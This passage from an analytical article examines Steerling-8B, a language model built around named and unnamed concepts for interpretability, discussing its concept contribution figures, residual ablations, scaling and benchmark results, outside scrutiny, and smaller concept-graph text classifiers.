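The figure rose to 0.893 after training the model to follow instructions. However, it still counts contributions that cancel each other out. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a token's logit, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The formula gives 6/7, or 0.86, although the final logit is 1, the same as the residual alone would give.

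Madsen and colleagues do not report a separate share for the named concepts, so a total of 0.876 could be 0.7 from named concepts and 0.176 from unnamed ones, or the reverse. In the finished model, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each token. Most of the named concepts are topics, so the unnamed ones probably handle much of the grammar.

Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model can work from its concepts, but it again doesn't separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how well the model performs with only the named ones.

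A smaller model trained without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. The residual may therefore be important during training even if the finished model can mostly do without it.

Unnamed concepts can get names later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names concepts by the tokens they promote most. It describes one concept for British spellings and another for the word "you" in six languages. These concepts were somewhat less coherent than the supervised ones, mostly scoring 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure computed from the model's representations. Names added this way are post-hoc explanations, even though the concepts themselves are part of the model.

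### The cost at larger sizes

Madsen and colleagues conclude that adding concepts has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales, rather than a penalty that grows with model size. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with and without the concept module. With it, prediction error fell slightly faster as computing power increased. This is partly because the module hurts small models badly, since it can take up 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

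The evidence for larger models is less direct. The small concept models used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range, while Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many as the largest of them. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. But the researchers did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so the effect of concepts on performance at that size is still extrapolated from smaller models.

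All four interpretability measures improved with computing power in the small models. For Steerling-8B, the fitted curves predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, slightly above the actual 0.876 and 3.77. But its alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then declined, possibly because the training schedules changed.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was well behind OLMo 2 7B. The gap to the mean was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of tests and five comparable models had a mean of 45.4%.

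These gaps do not isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and Steerling-8B saw little mathematics or code during pretraining. It also spent much of pretraining with more than half of the tokens hidden, which Madsen and colleagues blame for a decline in general knowledge. The other models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison shows that a model with concepts can be useful, but not that it can match the best current models.

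### Outside scrutiny

One objection, raised in a forum post that shares the title *Steerling-8B* with the release announcement, is that training on concept labels could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The steering results and the small effect of removing the residual count against the strongest version of this objection. The objection is harder to dismiss for the named concepts alone, because the published coverage figures combine them with the unnamed ones.

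Outsiders can investigate this because the weights are public. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer. A useful test would change one named concept at a time, hold the residual fixed, and compare the predicted and observed logits. Guide Labs released the code for running the model but not for training it, which makes it much harder to test how different labels would have changed the concepts.

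### Smaller models for classifying text

For a single classification task, the list of concepts can be much shorter. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for tasks such as sorting news stories and judging reviews. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a general model, but a narrow list is an advantage in a classifier because a person can read and check all of it.

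*Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) also models how the concepts depend on one another. A large language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for a task and links each to the earlier concepts it depends on. For a restaurant review, judgements of the food and the service lead to an overall impression, which leads to the verdict. A small model then learns a separate predictor for each concept from the large model's answers. Each predictor takes as input the text and the outputs of the predictors for the concepts it depends on.

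An ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept from the text alone, so it misses the links between concepts. Yu and Zhao prove that, if the concepts follow a graph of such links, the bottleneck's extra error equals the dependence left among the concepts once the text is known. Their graph model was more accurate than both a flat bottleneck and a network without concepts on all eight text benchmarks they tried.

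The program also uses the teacher's answers to choose which concepts to keep. It drops a concept if the answers are close to an even split between yes and no, which Yu and Zhao take as a sign that the teacher cannot label it consistently. But it would also drop a clear concept that is present in half of the texts.

The graph does not guarantee that the verdict depends on the concepts, because the final predictor also receives the text directly. But a user could check which concepts influence the verdict with a measurement that Yu and Zhao use to make training more efficient. To decide which predictors to retrain, their program corrects one concept, recomputes everything that depends on it and measures how much the final loss falls.
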